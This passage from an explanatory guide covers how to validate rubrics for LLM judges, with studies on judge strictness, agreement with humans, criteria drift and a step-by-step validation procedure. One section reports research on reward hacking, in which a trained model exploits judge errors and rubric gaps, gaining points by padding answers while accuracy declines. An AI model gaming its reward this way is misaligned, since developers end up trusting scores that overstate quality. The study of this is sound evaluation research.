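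Averaging a judge's normal scores with its converted reversed-scale scores improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, compared with a single normal score. But averaging two scores usually helps. Compared with averages of two normal or two reversed scores, the mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of 20 cases. Reversing the scale is therefore more useful for identifying judges that are sensitive to scale direction than for correcting their scores.

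## How can evaluators tell whether their criteria are the right ones?

A rubric can fail in several ways. The judge may misapply a criterion, different judges may interpret the same criterion differently, or the criteria may leave out what people care about. Each problem needs its own test, because a judge can do well on one test and badly on another.

Suppose a railway tests its chatbot with the question "My train didn't run. Can I get my money back?" The rubric's only criterion is that the reply explains the refund rules for every type of ticket. One reply is "Yes, all of it. Tap 'Refund' next to your booking." The other sets out the rules for six types of ticket but doesn't mention that passengers get a full refund when a train doesn't run. Five judges all pass the long reply and fail the short one.

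| Question | How to test it | Result for the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge apply the criterion as written? | Compare its verdicts with those of people using the same criterion | Yes |
| Do judges agree with each other? | Have several judges grade the same replies | Yes |
| Does the criterion capture what people value? | Ask passengers who haven't seen it which reply they prefer | No, they prefer the short one |

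A better judge would make the same choice, since the mistake is in the criterion.

### Does the judge follow the wording?

Evaluators can check a criterion by reversing it and leaving everything else unchanged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* describes such a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. A judge that follows the rubric should reverse its verdict every time, but the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases with responses from the model Gemma and 32.2% with responses from LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may be faulty, but these probably don't explain most of the unchanged verdicts because the researchers also checked the criteria by hand.

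Negative criteria can confuse even a judge that understands them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a criterion that a reply meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. In the test case, the user had supplied everything necessary, and the reply consisted only of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the reply asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail, then recorded the criterion as met. Han and Kim caught this error before the main experiment by giving each judge some responses that were clearly good and some that were clearly bad. Evaluators can do this check for every criterion with little work.

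### Stricter or more lenient than people

A judge may understand a criterion but require more, or less, than people do. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) grades research plans on ten items per research goal. Its judge passes an item only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven guidelines, which cover matters such as detail, cost and overlooked flaws. Human experts were more lenient and generally passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They passed 73.8% of the items for one model's plans.

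Under the strict rule, Claude Sonnet 4 passed only 24.1% of the items for reference plans based on published papers. These were different plans, and many were vague, so the two percentages don't measure the gap exactly.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a difference in the other direction. The paper studies which values AI agents favour while carrying out tasks. Three psychologists and an LLM judge scored records of the agents' actions on 1,080 items, with 0 for no support, 1 for partial support and 2 for clear support. The judge's score matched the human score exactly on 91.8% of the items. In the most common disagreement, the judge gave a 2 where the people saw only partial support and gave a 1.

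The instructions may explain why the two studies differ. Dong and colleagues told the psychologists to choose the lower defensible score when the evidence was ambiguous, but the judge's prompt had no such rule. In the study of research plans, the judge had the stricter rule. Goel and colleagues also report that the smaller models they could run themselves were too lenient until the prompt made them list a plan's weaknesses first. Neither study shows that LLM judges are inherently strict or lenient. An evaluator who wants comparable scores should give people and LLM judges the same rule for partial success.

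### When judges agree with each other but not with people

When several judges disagree about a response, the obvious suspect is an unclear criterion. Han and Kim tested whether clarifying such criteria helps if nobody consults a person:

1. A model splits each rubric into short clauses.
2. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apply the clauses to a development sample.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrites the clauses that caused the most disagreement, using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it adds an example that all five judges passed and one that all five failed.

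As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. The researchers then compared the judges' scores with existing human labels. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges and, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement with people uses a different measure for each dataset, so those figures are comparable only within a row:

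| | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: judges with each other | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| News summaries: judges with people | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| Medical replies: judges with each other | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| Medical replies: judges with people | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Conversations: judges with each other | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
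| Conversations: judges with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses clearly brought the judges closer to each other, but not to the human experts. The other two datasets showed no clear gain of either kind. For medical replies, this may be because the rewritten clauses affected only 15% of the cases.

In this procedure, the model rewrites a clause without information about how the human annotators interpreted it. For example, "relevant" could mean that a summary includes every important point or that it leaves out unimportant ones. If the rewrite uses the first meaning and the annotators used the second, the judges will agree with each other and still be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the annotators' instructions to decide what the clauses should mean. The rewriting model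 and three of the five judges were Claude models, so a more varied panel might produce different results.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges and three human raters on the same 1,182 answers. The answers were in eight Indian languages and covered health, finance and everyday life. These are the average correlations between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people:

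| | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

Task quality covers requirements that a rater can verify. The paper calls the other two rubrics subjective, although "hallucinations" usually means false claims. On linguistic acceptability, the LLM judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people far less than people agreed with one another. Agreement among the judges therefore doesn't show that they can replace human raters.

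The five judges included GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, and newer judges may do better, especially in English.

Averaging the scores of more judges did not solve the problem. It cancels out errors that each judge makes separately, but not errors that they share.

### A comparison that flatters the judge

Evaluators often compare a judge with the average of several raters, then compare that result with how well two individual raters agree. This favours the judge because an average contains less random error than one person's scores. If the raters' scores have a similar spread, the effect is easy to calculate. With *k* raters, a judge–person correlation of *r*, and a person–person correlation of *h*:

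correlation with the average = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)h))

For task quality, this gives 0.418 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.474)) ≈ 0.52, which matches the 0.519 that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. The judges now seem to exceed the human figure of 0.474, although their scores have not changed.

To compare an LLM judge fairly with a human rater, evaluators can set aside one of three raters and measure both that rater and the judge against the average of the other two. When Mukherjee and colleagues did this, the average judge did slightly worse than the human rater on task quality, and the best judge did slightly better. On the other two rubrics, even the best judge did clearly worse than the human rater.

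### Which changes to a rubric bring judges closer to people?

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* tested edits to rubrics for student essays and for InFoBench's yes-or-no questions. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old. For essays, the researchers added background information and three human-scored examples (high, medium and low), and had the judge score each criterion in a separate call. Together, these changes raised GPT-4o's agreement with people (Kendall's tau) from 0.439 to 0.554 on word choice in one set of essays, but only from 0.696 to 0.698 on content in another set, where agreement was already high.

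For the InFoBench questions, most of the improvement in GPT-4o's agreement with people came from asking each question in a separate call. Agreement was 0.167 when GPT-4o answered all the questions about a response in one call, because it answered "yes" far too often, and 0.464 when it answered them separately. Adding examples as well raised agreement only to 0.471, perhaps because the examples used different questions from the ones the judge had to answer.

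Splitting an overall score into separate criteria didn't always improve GPT-4o's agreement with people. On the essays with the most complicated overall rubric, it agreed with people slightly better on most of the separate criteria than on the overall score. On the other two sets of essays, whose rubrics were simpler, it agreed with them better on the overall score than on most of the separate criteria. An evaluator therefore has less reason to split a rubric that is already simple.

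The scored essays may have helped because people had scored them, which showed the judge how human readers distinguish a good essay from a mediocre one. Han and Kim's examples, which didn't help, showed only what the judges already agreed on. Examples also gave HREF's best prompt its small lead.

### Criteria change as people read

Evaluators often don't know exactly what they want until they see what a model produces. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners write checks for a system that used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or organisations from a tweet.

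Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes. Some also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another was unsure what to do about hashtags and explained, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

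Participants could also mean different things by the same criterion. All of them had a criterion against hashtags, but when a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the system to leave Nike out and another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check for the hashtag character, which suited only the second participant.

Criteria written before anyone has read a response are partly guesses. The annotators for RubricBench deliberately wrote theirs this way, which stops people from tailoring the criteria to a response they like but makes unexpected faults easier to miss. The experts behind ComplexConstraints read several responses first. One participant in the 2024 study recommended looking at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) adds that people need to compare responses that deserve different scores, because a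 criterion that all of them meet can't explain the difference.

Revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. Changing "all" to "most" may correct an unreasonable demand, or it may mean that the evaluator has got used to the system's mistakes. It also means that grades given before the change can't be compared with those given after it. The evaluator can revise the criteria while reading one set of responses, but should then finalize the wording, regrade that set and test the rubric on responses that weren't used to write it.

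### What changes when a model trains against the criteria?

In one common method, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes and the gaps in the rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two problems. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results against the same rubrics.

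With GPT-4o mini as the judge, many of the gains were false. Early in training on medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the model had newly earned credit for, and by the end they rejected 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges wrongly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something it needed to state, or covered the right topic without making the right claim.

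A better judge did not fix the rubrics, however. The panel also compared medical answers from the trained model with answers from the original model. With the rubric in the prompt, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training changed the ratings given without the rubric as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
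|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewards a response for including something, such as a fact or a warning. Less than 9% depends on checking that claims are true or that unwanted content is absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong, so the model can earn points by adding material. The railway's criterion would reward the same behaviour. The study can't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, and the preference for the original model comes from LLM judges, not physicians.

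Training against a rubric can also produce answers that people prefer. Goel and colleagues limited research plans to 750 words so that the model couldn't gain points by padding them. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, though they more often found the original model's plans easier to carry out. The training judge became unreliable after about 120 training steps, when its scores kept rising but Claude Sonnet 4's stopped keeping pace, so the team used the model from step 100.

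A more accurate judge isn't always better for training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings but led to better test results in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they produce fewer ties. If eight responses all meet a criterion, a true-or-false judge gives them the same score and the model learns nothing about which is best, while a rating can still separate a barely adequate response from an excellent one. The test results were rubric scores from a stronger judge, so the study can't show whether people would prefer the responses.

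Developers can watch for some of these problems during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family regrades responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps. If the training judge passes more and more criteria that the stronger judge rejects, the model is probably exploiting the training judge's errors. This check can miss a gap in the rubric because both judges use the same criteria. To find gaps, developers need comparisons of responses made without the rubric, preferably by people.

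Evaluators can also add criteria as new faults appear. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), one criterion added during training discouraged listing too many things. That criterion might have helped with the medical answers.

### A validation procedure

An evaluator who wants to know whether scenario-specific criteria are worth using could proceed as follows for each scenario:

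1. **Draft the criteria.** Read at least 20 responses of varying quality, write the criteria, and try each one on a clear pass and a clear fail.
2. **Collect human labels.** Choose about 400 real prompts, with two responses to each. Have three people who resemble the intended users, or experts if the task needs them, pick the better response without seeing the criteria.
3. **Split the data by prompt.** Use 100 prompts for development and hold back the other 300. If several prompts use the same article or conversation, keep them together, as Han and Kim did.
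4. **Check how the judge applies the criteria.** Have people grade about 50 of the development responses item by item and compare their verdicts with the judge's.
5. **Review the errors and revise.** Read the development pairs on which the judge and the human majority disagree, correct the rubric, and then fix its wording.
6. **Run the control.** Grade the 300 held-out pairs with the new rubric and with a generic one, using the same judge, settings and number of calls. If the judge compares the responses directly, use both orders.

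The numbers are suggestions, but the last step needs a fairly large sample. Suppose the new rubric corrects the judge's choice on 36 of the 300 held-out pairs and makes it wrong on 18 others. The net gain is 18 pairs, or 6 percentage points. The earlier formula for comparing two prompts gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. The new rubric is probably better, but the gain could be too small to justify the extra work. The evaluator should also measure how often the judge and one rater each agree with the other two raters, to see how much room for improvement remains.

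During the error review, it helps to sort the disagreements by cause:

| What the reviewer finds | What to try |
|---|---|
| The judge misread the criterion or the response | Simpler wording, a scored example or separate calls |
| The judge was stricter or more lenient than people | A rule for partial success |
| The three people disagreed with each other | Nothing yet, since the pair may have no clear winner, as often happens with stories |
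| The judge applied every criterion correctly, but people chose the other response | A new criterion, a different weight or the removal of a criterion |

The railway's problem belongs in the last row. A reviewer would notice that passengers kept choosing the short reply, and could replace the criterion with "tells the passenger whether they can get a refund and how to claim it".

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also recommends testing whether the order or style of responses changes a judge's verdicts. An evaluator can run this test on the development pairs, for example by adding headings and bold type to one response without changing its content.

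The labels are the main expense. Three people judging 400 pairs make 1,200 choices per scenario, or 12,000 for a list like Themis's ten scenarios and nearly 70,000 for one as long as Auto-J's. An evaluator with a small budget could start with the scenarios that users need most and keep the generic rubric for the rest. If the evaluator changes the rubric after seeing the held-out results, the next test needs new prompts. A new judge model also needs a new test, because a sentence that helps one judge can harm another, as Claude Sonnet's maths results showed.
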